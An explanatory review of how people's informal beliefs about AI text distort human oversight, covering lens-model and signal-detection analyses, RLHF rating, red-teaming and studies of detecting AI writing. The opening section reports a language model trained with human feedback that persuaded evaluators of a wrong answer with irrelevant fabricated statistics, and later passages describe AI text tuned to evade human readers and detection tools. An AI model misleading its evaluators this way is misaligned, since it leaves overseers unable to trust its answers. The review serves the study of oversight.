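# Folk theories of what AI output looks like, and how they distort human oversight

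## What is a folk theory of AI output, and how does it enter oversight?

A folk theory of AI output is an informal, often unspoken belief about what AI-generated text sounds like or what mistakes AI systems make. These systems are mostly large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People rely on such beliefs when they guess whether a machine wrote an essay and when they check a machine's work. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world now call for human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that this oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. But the person checking an answer often can't see directly whether it is right, and so judges it partly by how it looks.

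*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) contains a clear case. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could consult the passage and see a language model's answer and argument. One question, about open-access journals, which are free to readers, was whether redirecting funds would improve the publications or bring publishers more money. The model wrongly chose the second option. Its argument consisted of quotations that included a study's date, researchers' names and sums such as $16 billion a year for the US economy. The evaluator agreed, commenting that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

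Wen and colleagues class the statistics as fabricated. The statistics were also irrelevant, since a gain to the US economy is no evidence of a gain to publishers. An earlier version of the model had defended the same wrong answer in plain prose with no figures. We can't tell from one comment why the evaluator agreed. But if the evaluator took exact figures as a sign that somebody had looked them up, the evaluator was relying on a folk theory that is reasonable for much human writing but not for this output.

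### An informal explanation, whoever holds it

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes folk theories as intuitive explanations of how a technology works, usually incomplete and often tacit, which steer what people do with it. A researcher can hold a folk theory alongside the technical account, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation and not the person's expertise. In support of this from outside AI, *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* cites experiments in which expert biologists under time pressure fell back on the intuition that plants are not alive, and physical scientists endorsed statements like "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". An evaluator with three minutes to judge an AI output is under similar pressure and may also fall back on a folk theory.

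Many folk theories of language models, on Lin's account, began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data sources and social harm, and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with file compression. Then people lifted the phrases out of their arguments and used them as complete descriptions. Lin sorts the results into six misconceptions:

- The models are just autocomplete.
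- They return the average of the internet.
- They only replay memorised training text.
- They remember everything a user tells them, or nothing.
- Training on human feedback adds a removable filter to a neutral core.
- They think like humans, or understand nothing at all.

Each is partly true. Models do start out by learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and they do sometimes reproduce training text verbatim. The mistake is to treat one feature as a description of the whole system, and Lin explains it by four distinctions that people miss. They confuse a model's original training objective with the finished product built around it, and the full range of text a model could produce with the samples that one set of settings yields. They also confuse what the model's weights encode with what is in the current conversation and what the product stores elsewhere. Finally,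 they confuse competence at a task with agency, meaning beliefs and intentions of one's own.

Most of these are theories about how models work, from which people infer what the text will look like. Someone who thinks a model averages the internet will expect bland prose. Lin replies that blandness usually comes from product choices, such as cautious sampling settings and uniform prompts, so the expectation may hold for a default chatbot but fail for the same model under different settings. Someone who thinks of a model as autocomplete will expect sentences that sound right but are false. Lin finds a version of this expectation in the publication policy of the Association for Psychological Science, which warns that the models can generate "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" content. That can happen, but Lin objects that the wording treats fluent language as opposed to sound science,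 and leaves out whether the system looked anything up or anyone checked the result.

Such beliefs affect behaviour. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with ordinary chatbot users and found that their folk theories shaped their strategies for using the tools. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 people go through a hotel booking with ChatGPT and with Google's Gemini and draw where their data went. Participants had a simpler picture of ChatGPT, whose add-on services came from outside companies, and they trusted it more. The study was about privacy and compared only two products, so it at most hints at how a simple picture affects trust in a system's answers.

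### Beliefs about style and beliefs about failure

The expectation that AI prose will be bland is a belief about style, while the expectation that it will contain plausible falsehoods is a belief about where and how AI goes wrong. The same person can be right about one and very wrong about the other.

Beliefs about style most obviously affect attribution, the judgement of whether a human or an AI wrote a text. For instance, readers take first-person pronouns and mentions of personal experience as signs of a human author. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) counts both among the plausible but invalid rules that people follow. Judging correctness is a separate task, and an evaluator of AI output usually knows already that a machine produced it. Recognising machine prose doesn't help the evaluator decide which of two machine-written answers is true. A reader who can't tell a chatbot's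 essay from a student's may still be very good at finding a wrong date in it.

The two kinds of belief can still interfere with each other. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a neutral and a manipulative chatbot reply. Participants readily flagged blatant manipulation, such as simulated authority or sexualised role-play. They often missed flattery, politeness and verbosity used for the same ends, because their beliefs about how chatbots normally sound hid the failure. The study was small and used ready-made scenarios, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

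### The lens model: cue use and cue validity

A cue is any feature, such as a typo, a long word, a confident tone or a statistic, from which a reader infers something not directly visible. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's mid-twentieth-century lens model is the standard way to ask whether people use cues well. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, illustrate it with a tourist estimating the heights of skyscrapers in Manhattan. The tourist can't measure a building, but can count its floors, compare it with its neighbours, or remember the height of a building at home. These cues form the lens. Cue validity is how closely a cue tracks the true height, and cue use is how much weight the tourist gives it. A guide reveals the true height after each guess, so over many guesses the tourist can learn to give each cue the weight its validity warrants.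 An evaluator who never finds out which accepted answers were wrong lacks this feedback.

In lens-model studies, researchers fit two statistical models to the same cues, one predicting the truth and one predicting the judge's answers. Leaving out a usually small term for non-linear knowledge, the accuracy of the judge is then

r = G × R_e × R_s

where r is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. R_e measures how well the cues predict the truth at all, R_s how consistently the judge applies the same weights, and G how well the judge's weighting matches the correct one. Take two invented evaluators, both with R_s = 0.9. One has a flawless theory (G = 1) and poor cues (R_e = 0.3). The other has perfect cues (R_e = 1) and a poor theory (G = 0.3). Both end up at r = 0.27. Correcting beliefs would help only the second.

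Poor judgement alone doesn't prove that a folk theory is to blame. People are bad at detecting lies, and *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses built on the lens model, found that this is mainly because liars show little sign of lying. The cues people use match the cues to actual deception rather well, contrary to the common explanation that people watch for the wrong signs. The paper also found that eye contact, which people name as a sign of lying, only weakly affected their judgements (r = −0.15). The cues people say they use can differ from the ones that influence them, so a survey of beliefs about AI can't replace measuring which cues people use.

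Expertise doesn't guarantee accurate judgment. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had essentially no correlation with how long the patients lived (r = −0.001). In another study, thirteen executives, managers and salespeople predicted advertising sales for *Time* magazine, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with actual sales. The pathologists' correlation alone doesn't show whether they read the wrong features or the slides held little information about survival.

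Researchers studying AI answers often have data on only the judge's half of the lens, which is how an answer's features relate to people's perceptions of it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models in late 2023. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names in an answer had almost no such association, which suggests that evaluators who are won over by statistics may not be typical. The ratings measure perception rather than validity, so they can't show whether the longer answers really were more factual.

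### Misses and false alarms

An evaluator who accepts a wrong answer makes a miss, and one who flags or rejects a correct answer raises a false alarm. (Wen and colleagues call a miss a "false positive" because they count approval as the positive result.) The terms come from signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues propose as a framework for oversight. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, how ready that person is to report an error on given evidence. A more suspicious evaluator will have fewer misses and more false alarms without being any better at telling errors from correct outputs.

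An invented example shows how a folk theory can become less reliable. An AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Awkward wording appears in 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and a rater flags every awkward answer. The developers then polish the system's prose until only 5% of the answers in each group are awkward. The facts in the answers and the rater's rule don't change.

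| | Before polishing | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 5 |
| Misses | 70 | 95 |
| False alarms | 90 | 45 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 25% | 10% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 8% | 10% |

Before the polishing, the rule was crude but useful, since a flagged answer was two and a half times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. Afterwards, a flagged answer is no more likely to be wrong than any other. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, drops from about 0.76 to zero. It is the difference between the rates of flagging wrong and right answers, after each rate is converted to a standard normal score. The rater sees only that the number of flagged answers has fallen from 120 to 50, so the system seems to have improved.

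### Where raters and red-teamers come in

Raters are evaluators who give scores or preferences, and their judgements can go straight into a model's training. The main route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, people judge a set of outputs. They might score several answers to one prompt from 1 to 100, or pick the better of two. Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because asking a human about every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs earn high predicted scores. A rater's mistaken belief enters at the first step, and the other two carry it into the language model. If raters mark down awkward wording, the reward model will predict low scores for it, and training will push the language model towards smooth prose whether or not its facts improve.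 That is one way the polishing in the example could come about. Beliefs about failure enter the same way. Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators checked computer programs with about 2.4 simple tests each and avoided complicated inputs. Time pressure may explain some of that, but the evaluators' approval still covers only what they tested. And because RLHF changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, as Lin stresses, developers can't simply remove the raters' preferences afterwards, as they could with a separate filter.

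Unlike a rater, who judges whatever outputs come up, a red-teamer searches for inputs or situations in which a system misbehaves. That might mean posing as a user with a harmful request, rewording a question until the system's safeguards fail, or setting an AI agent a task that it can finish fastest by breaking a rule. Developers use the findings to repair a system or to decide whether to release it. Beliefs about failure shape where red-teamers look, since nobody can try every input, and what they recognise as a failure. A red-teamer who expects misbehaviour to be crude may spend a week on crude provocations and overlook a polite, well-organised reply that is subtly wrong. A count of missed failures also leaves out those that never appeared because nobody thought to try the inputs that would have produced them.

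## How well can people tell AI text from human text?

In studies, ordinary readers usually do little better than chance at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text, but some readers are right nearly every time. Studies seem to disagree mostly because they tested different readers, and partly because they used different texts and posed the question differently.

### Ordinary readers

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, paid 780 crowdworkers to judge whether each of five texts was written by a human or a machine. The texts were stories, local news articles or recipes, most of them little more than 100 words long. Each crowdworker saw human texts mixed with output from either GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3. They were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, when random guessing would give 50%. About two thirds of the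 guesses in the GPT-3 groups were "human".

The reasons readers gave help explain this. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the points were about form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only 25% were about content. One reader thought AI usually had terrible grammar, which was no longer true of GPT-3. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from formality, spelling mistakes and clarity, which some took as evidence of a human and others as evidence of a machine.

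Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new readers one of three short trainings. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 53% after three side-by-side comparisons, and 55% after three practice texts with explained answers. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference. They also led readers to look in more sensible places, doubling the share of comments about content from 25% to 50%, but these readers were still wrong 45% of the time.

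Later experiments have mostly found similar results. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) measured accuracy of 50–52% across six experiments with 4,600 people, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who moved a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human". The machine texts came from six models, from small open ones such as Gemma 7B to GPT-4o. Average ratings of human and machine texts did not differ reliably (p = 0.38), and every model's average was near the middle of the scale. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, which Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

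This evidence is weaker than it appears. About 98% of the texts came from machines, so if participants saw them in that proportion, only around 46 judgements concerned human writing. That is enough to rule out a large difference but not a modest one. A participant who always answered "machine" would have been right about 98% of the time, so the rise and fall in accuracy may only reflect how suspicious people were. The reported median of 12 texts per participant also doesn't fit the other figures. If half of the 1,054 participants judged at least 12 texts each, they alone would have made more than 6,300 judgements.

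*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices. Of their 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. Hungarian readers of narrative texts scored 66%. People who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot scored 85%, while unwarned people in the same study scored 52%. Many of the other estimates were for fairly formulaic texts, such as restaurant reviews, radiology reports, exam questions and application essays.

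"Clearly above 50%" is a demanding standard here, because Ramos based the margin of error on the number of raters and ignored how many texts each one judged. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%, but neither score counted, because with two raters the 95% interval for even a perfect score extends down to 34%. The count of only two results clearly above 50% is therefore too pessimistic about small groups of specialists. But most of the larger text studies in the review had results near 50%.

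### Readers who are nearly always right

The review searched a single database, and its 30 studies don't include the best-known contrary result. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. For each human article, a model wrote a counterpart with the same title and subtitle. The freelancers judged the articles one at a time and never learned which ones they had got wrong.

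Russell and colleagues first asked five freelancers to judge whether each of 60 articles was written by AI or by a human. Four were non-experts who didn't use large language models (LLMs) for writing. They recognised 56.7% of the AI articles but also mislabelled about 52% of the human ones. The fifth edited LLM output every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to the fifth, who did about as well. On average, these five experts recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled 3.3% of the human ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, was roughly 3.3, compared with 0.1 for the non-experts. The non-experts were nearly as confident, averaging 4.0 out of 5 compared with the experts' 4.4.

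The experts then read another 240 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong on just one of the 300. Individually they were less accurate, scoring 96%, 96%, 95%, 88% and 79% when each expert's results on human and AI articles are averaged.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and originality in 24%. Non-experts also looked at vocabulary, but they took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". The experts expected more grammatical mistakes in human articles than in AI ones, and non-experts expected the opposite.

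Russell and colleagues also tried to disguise the AI articles. After an extra round of paraphrasing, the experts' majority vote was still right about every article. For a harder test, they compiled the experts' cues into a guidebook and told o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write articles that would get past a reader who followed it. The majority vote was again right about all 60 articles in the batch.

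But one expert recognised none of the 30 disguised articles, and had earlier recognised only 17% of o1-pro's undisguised ones. In the three batches before those, where the AI articles came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same expert had recognised between 87% and 100% of them. The expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both freely. The expert received no feedback, which would have shown that this rule failed for the new model. Another expert still caught 90% of the disguised articles but mislabelled 23% of the human ones in that batch, up from at most 7% before.

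Experts do well in other languages too. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 native speakers of nine languages, all with a background in language technology and experience of AI text. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% over nearly 8,800 examples. It was 100% on Russian news, but only 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% on tweets in Arabic dialects. Often just one person judged a set, so it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects difficult text or a weak judge. Readers usually saw a human text beside a machine text and only had to say which was which.

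### Does feedback teach the skill?

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech readers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. For every pair, GPT-4o continued the opening of a human text in the same style, so the two passages were similar in topic and manner. One group learned the right answer after each pair, while the other learned its results only at the end.

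The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time, and the group without it 55.4%. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each further pair for readers who got feedback, but didn't rise for the others. Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Readers without it made the most mistakes when they felt most certain, and were right less than half the time when they rated their confidence at the top of the seven-point scale. A few of these readers were wrong so consistently that they were probably following a rule that got AI and human text backwards.

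The study's preprint, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), contains a likely example of such a rule. Readers found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time, but tended to assume the more readable passage was human. Feedback weakened that assumption but did not remove it.

The evidence for feedback is mixed, since Milička and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found no gain from it. And 65% is well below the accuracy of Russell's experts, who had no feedback during their experiment. Those experts may have had a similar kind of feedback at work, though, because a person who edits a chatbot's drafts for a living always knows which words came from the machine. That might also explain why frequent LLM users in the Czech study did no better than people who seldom used them, as asking a chatbot for facts or code gives much less practice in noticing how it writes.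 Both explanations are guesses, because neither study tested them.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Texts | Models | Readers | Feedback | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | English stories, news, recipes; about 100 words | GPT-3 | 390 untrained crowdworkers | None | Single texts | 50% |
| Loth and colleagues | News texts | Six, up to GPT-4o | 1,054 members of the public | Not stated | Single texts, rated on a slider | No reliable separation |
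| Russell and colleagues, non-experts | English articles under 1,000 words | GPT-4o | 4 freelancers | None | Single texts | 52% |
| Russell and colleagues, experts | English articles under 1,000 words | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | 5 freelancers who write with LLMs | None | Single texts | 91% individually, 99.7% by majority |
| Wang and colleagues, multilingual study | Tweets, news, essays and more in nine languages | Eleven | 19 language-technology specialists | Labelled examples beforehand for some sets | Mostly pairs | 87.6% |
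| Milička and colleagues | Czech, many genres; about 100 words | GPT-4o | 254, many of them students | None, or after each pair | Pairs | 55.4% without, 65.1% with |

Among these studies, only Russell's opening batch had experienced and inexperienced readers judge the same articles, with the same task and no feedback. The gap between them, about 95% against 52%, therefore can't come from differences in the length, genre or source of the texts. But the result rests on nine people, and the experts may differ from the non-experts in other ways, such as how closely they read for a living. Even so, experience of writing with LLMs is the best-supported explanation of the disagreement.

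Text length probably matters too, because an overused phrase has few chances to appear in 100 words. But more text doesn't help a reader who is looking for the wrong things. Russell's non-experts read much longer texts than Clark's crowdworkers and were hardly any more accurate.

Picking the AI text out of a pair is easier than judging a single text, and signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of the difference. An unbiased reader with sensitivity d′ is right with probability Φ(d′/2) on single texts and Φ(d′/√2) on pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same reader with d′ = 2 would score 84% on single texts and 92% on pairs. By this conversion, the multilingual readers' 87.6% on pairs would be about 79% on single texts, and the Czech readers' 65% would be about 61%. Using pairs therefore raises both groups' scores somewhat, but doesn't explain the gap between them.

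Pooling readers' judgements has a larger effect, at least for good readers. If five people are each right 91% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict will be right about 99% of the time. The near-perfect majority in Russell's experiment is about what the individual scores would lead one to expect. One expert's accuracy collapsed, but this hardly affected the majority verdict because the other four were using different cues. Five readers who are each right 55% of the time would reach only 59% together, and five who are guessing would stay at 50%. A teacher who suspects a student's essay usually has only one reader's judgement to go on.

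No simple rule links genre or model to how well people can spot AI text. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers told the specialists' answers from the chatbots' with 83.1% accuracy, although technical texts in Ramos's review were generally hard to tell apart. Better models aren't always harder to spot. Crowdworkers did worse with GPT-3 than with GPT-2, and GPT-4o was harder to recognise than a smaller model on Arabic tweets. But in the multilingual study, one Italian reader scored 88% on news by a small model adapted to Italian and 100% on news by GPT-4o.

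No 2026 study appears to have retested expert readers on current models. Experts may now find the task harder because some familiar giveaways are fading. GPT-5.4 uses significantly fewer em dashes, according to *StoryScope* (2026). Russell's experts did cope with two changes of model during one study, but only as a group, not individually.

### What a score of 50% shows

A score of 50% means only that particular readers couldn't tell particular texts apart, and the texts may still differ measurably. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 Japanese public comments by people with 350 by seven models. A statistical classifier sorted the texts with 99.8% accuracy by counting function words, pairs of adjacent parts of speech, and phrase patterns. The researchers then showed 403 people one comment from each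 model and one by a human. Only 45% recognised the human comment as human. For the machine comments, the share of correct answers ranged from 26% for OpenAI's o1 to 57% for Claude 3.5. Because there was only one comment per model, those differences may have more to do with the particular comments than with the models. In the lens equation, a low R_e can't explain the readers' poor results, because the features predicted authorship almost perfectly. The readers either used the features badly or couldn't notice them, since people don't normally count particles as they read.

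Newer AI writing still contains these cues. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts and mislabelled one of 9,687 human ones. On a smaller set of documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose only 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. The study didn't test human readers, so it doesn't show how many of these cues a person could learn to see.

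A reader who mistakes signs of AI writing for signs of human writing can also average 50%. The person who judged the Arabic tweets for the multilingual study scored 50.1% overall. On tweets in Levantine dialect, this reader labelled 85% of GPT-4o's tweets human, but only 69% of the human-written ones. Such a reader has noticed a difference but misread it, and might improve more quickly with feedback than a reader to whom all the tweets look the same.

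The right benchmark is not always 50%. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, people scored 19%, but they could also answer "mixture", which was wrong for any text that was purely human or purely AI. Without those answers, they were right in 8 of their 31 remaining verdicts on such texts. That is still worse than guessing, but the 19% isn't comparable with Clark's 50%.

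A high detection score doesn't measure how well someone catches errors. Russell and colleagues didn't check whether their articles were factually accurate, because accuracy didn't seem to be an important cue for their readers.

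## Which cues do people use, and do the cues work?

Readers trying to tell AI text from human text use a few cues that work and many that are useless or misleading. To show this, researchers have to measure both which cues readers use and which cues work, on the same texts. Many studies only ask readers for their reasons, which establishes neither.

### Six experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) has the fullest measurements of which cues people use and whether those cues work. It reports six experiments with 4,600 people and 7,600 self-descriptions of 30 to 90 words, taken from the profiles of Airbnb hosts, OkCupid daters and freelancers looking for work. The AI profiles came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which date from 2019 and 2020. The researchers first trained these models further on tens of thousands of real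 profiles, so the output imitated how people write on such sites and didn't sound like a present-day chatbot.

In the three main experiments, accuracy stayed at 50–52% even when readers could earn a bonus for good results or learned after each profile whether they had been right. (The researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion of AI, but got similar results when they used the full five-point scale.)

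But the readers agreed with each other slightly more than chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges, was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is tiny, but too large to be luck across so many judgements. The readers must have shared some false beliefs about the signs of AI, because if they had agreed only by spotting real signs, they would have been right more often.

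### Comparing cue use with cue validity

To find those beliefs, Jakesch and colleagues asked readers in the main experiments to explain one of their judgements. About 40% of the reasons concerned content, 28% grammar and 24% tone. Guided by these reasons, the researchers measured about 180 features of each profile, such as word length and the share of pronouns. Software can't reliably recognise nonsense, so they also paid 1,300 other crowdworkers to mark profiles that were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A selection procedure then cut the list to 15 features.

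As in a lens-model study, the researchers fitted two regressions to these features, one to 38,866 judgements by readers and the other to the true source of 4,690 profiles. Both were logistic regressions, which suit yes-or-no outcomes. Each regression gives every feature an odds ratio. A value above 1 means that the feature goes with AI, a value below 1 means that it goes with a human author, and a value of 1 means no relation. This is how eight of the features came out:

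| Feature | Readers' suspicion of AI (cue use) | Actual AI authorship (cue validity) | Did the cue work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | Yes, but readers underused it |
| Grammar errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | No, wrong direction |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | No, wrong direction |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | No, wrong direction |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | No, wrong direction |
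| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 | No reliable link to the author |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 | No reliable link to the author |

Rare word pairs indicated a human author about as strongly as repetition indicated a machine, which makes sense because a language model tends to produce likely continuations. But readers found rare pairs slightly suspicious. They also trusted profiles that mentioned a husband or a daughter, although the models had learned from real profiles to mention families just as often.

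The values for cue use are all close to 1, so no single cue swayed readers much. Even using all the features, the researchers could predict a reader's answer only 57.6% of the time. Readers did share some beliefs, but these explain only a small part of each reader's decisions. The rest may have come from guesswork or from beliefs that other readers didn't share.

Language models can misuse cues in a similar way. Laubrock tested how well models spot fake reviews before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, all the models used length and detail as signs of a truthful review, although this cue was worthless (r = 0.03). They did not use first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue (r = −0.33).

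### Seeing a sign without using it

Jakesch and colleagues had crowdworkers mark profiles as nonsensical or repetitive, without asking them who had written the profiles. The crowdworkers marked 13.6% of the AI profiles as nonsensical, compared with 9.6% of the human ones, and 12.7% as repetitive, compared with 7.1%. The researchers then classified a profile as AI if at least one in three crowdworkers had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who had to name the source directly.

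So people could see some real signs of AI writing, but when they judged authorship they mixed these signs with misleading ones. The comparison favors the crowdworkers, though, because the rule combined the marks of two or three people while each reader judged alone. Based on the published rates, one crowdworker's marks would have been right about 55% of the time, assuming few profiles got both marks. A majority vote among three independent readers would have raised the readers' accuracy from 51.7% to only about 52.5%. The marks would therefore still have been more accurate than the readers' judgments, by roughly three percentage points for individuals and six for small groups.

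Readers who dropped every false belief and looked only for nonsense and repetition would still have been right just 58.8% of the time. Mistaken beliefs are therefore only part of the reason people did badly. These short imitations of real profiles also contained few signs that a reader could use.

### Choosing texts to fit readers' beliefs

If readers share beliefs about what human writing looks like, someone could pick AI texts that match those beliefs. Jakesch and colleagues tested this in their other three experiments. They generated many new profiles with the AI models, then used the statistical models of readers' judgements to score how human each one would seem. They kept the top fifth, drew 100 profiles from it for each type of site, and mixed these with human profiles and ordinary AI ones.

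New readers called the selected AI profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by humans and 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles. The effect was largest for freelancers, where readers called the selected profiles human 71% of the time. One of these describes "a mother of three and a grandmother of two" who lives in Iowa and loves to tell stories, and it hardly mentions any work a client might pay for.

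This is better evidence than the regressions alone, because the researchers predicted the judgements of people they hadn't yet tested. It doesn't show which feature caused the effect, since the selected profiles differed from the others in several ways at once. For two of the three sites, the scoring also relied on a language model trained on readers' answers, which may have picked up patterns outside the 15 features. But GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote both the selected and the ordinary profiles, so the researchers got this result by choosing among outputs, without improving the models.

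### When readers take the same cue in opposite ways

Some cues may have a weak average effect because readers hold strong but opposing opinions about them. In a sample of 800 explanations from the same study, readers cited errors as a sign of AI in 7% and as a sign of a human in 5%. An odds ratio of 1.05 for grammar errors could therefore mean that most readers ignored them, or that readers cared about them but disagreed about what they indicated.

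Readers also disagree about what good structure indicates. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) gave 42 students in New Zealand 20 short texts in which someone explained a decision, such as whether to buy a used car from a robot offering a suspiciously large discount. People wrote ten of the texts. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the other ten, and a second tool, Undetectable.AI, reworded them to get past detection software. Some students said good structure pointed to AI, and others said it pointed to a human.

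Unlike the readers of the profiles, the students tended to agree about mistakes. More than half mentioned spelling and grammar, and they generally took errors as a sign of a human writer because they thought an AI wouldn't make them. That was true of ChatGPT's original texts, in which the grammar checker Grammarly found no errors. But rewording the texts introduced errors, and the final AI versions had 13, compared with 10 in the human texts, so the students' reasonable belief about ChatGPT didn't help them tell these texts apart.

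The students were still right 76% of the time, because other cues worked. The human texts scored 80 on the Flesch reading ease scale, which suits an 11-year-old, while the AI texts scored 39, which suits a college student. Three quarters of the students mentioned vocabulary, and they generally associated formal, technical or uncommon words with AI. The readers of the profiles had a similar belief about long words, and it misled them. So whether a cue is reliable depends on the model, the genre and how the text was edited.

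Length has the same problem. Readers of the profiles were a little more likely to call a longer text human, while the students associated long texts with AI. The students also misjudged longer human texts more often, and Lebrun and colleagues suspect that the students took them for AI because of their length. But there were only ten human texts, so something else about the longest ones could have caused the same pattern.

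### Hunches that come before reasons

Readers who are asked for their cues may not have had any in mind when they decided. Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's Giving AI*, argue that readers often start from a "felt sense", a hunch that something is off which they can't yet put into words. They asked 76 people, mostly university teachers and students, to judge who or what had written abstracts of undergraduate research. Fifteen discussed three abstracts in small groups, one by a student, one by AI and one by both together. The other 61 took part online, comparing a student's abstract with an AI version, and 40 of them judged correctly. One participant said it was hard to pinpoint what had given the text away.

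When asked for reasons, readers most often pointed to grammar and sentence structure. They expected mistakes from students and correct grammar from AI, and some weren't sure how to judge an abstract without mistakes. They agreed that an opening rhetorical question felt human, but disagreed about whether people or machines were more likely to break the conventions of an abstract. One reader thought students couldn't handle dashes and semicolons, while another didn't expect semicolons from AI.

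Some readers noticed real features of the text but had no settled view of whether those features pointed to a human or an AI. One reported that the more they tried to explain their choice, "the more I think the reverse might be true". Another hoped that a human had written one abstract because it was engaging, posed a question and argued well, then feared for the same reasons that AI had written it.

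Discussion didn't help the participants. Four people in the groups initially judged all three abstracts correctly, but three of them then deferred to the others and settled on a wrong answer. That is too few people to show that discussion makes readers less accurate. Jakesch and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found that having to explain a judgement neither helped nor harmed readers' later accuracy. The interviews did reveal beliefs that a list of ready-made answers might have missed, but Velasquez and Teston used too few abstracts to measure whether, for example, rhetorical questions are more common in human writing.

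### Signs that readers can't see

Some valid cues are of no use to a person reading normally. Georgiou (2026), in *What Distinguishes AI-Generated from Human Writing?*, reviewed 40 studies and sorted the cues they reported into five families:

- Surface cues, such as word frequencies, punctuation and sentence patterns.
- Discourse cues, such as how a writer takes a position and guides the reader through an argument.
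- Content cues, such as whether claims have support and whether a described experience is plausible.
- Predictability, or how likely a language model would find each word given the words before it.
- Provenance cues, mainly watermarks, which are statistical patterns that developers build into AI text so that software can recognise it later.

Readers can't see a watermark, calculate how predictable each word is, or measure many surface cues, such as the frequency of function words. They can judge discourse and content, but that takes more effort and often some knowledge of the subject.

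None of the five families of cues worked in every setting. Surface cues often worked in short texts but changed with the genre, and discourse cues varied between academic disciplines. Paraphrasing made predictability a weaker cue, and mixing AI text with human text made watermarks harder to find. Georgiou also notes that the cues researchers describe aren't always the ones people use successfully. The review doesn't rank the cues by strength, and although surface cues came up most often, they are also the easiest to measure.

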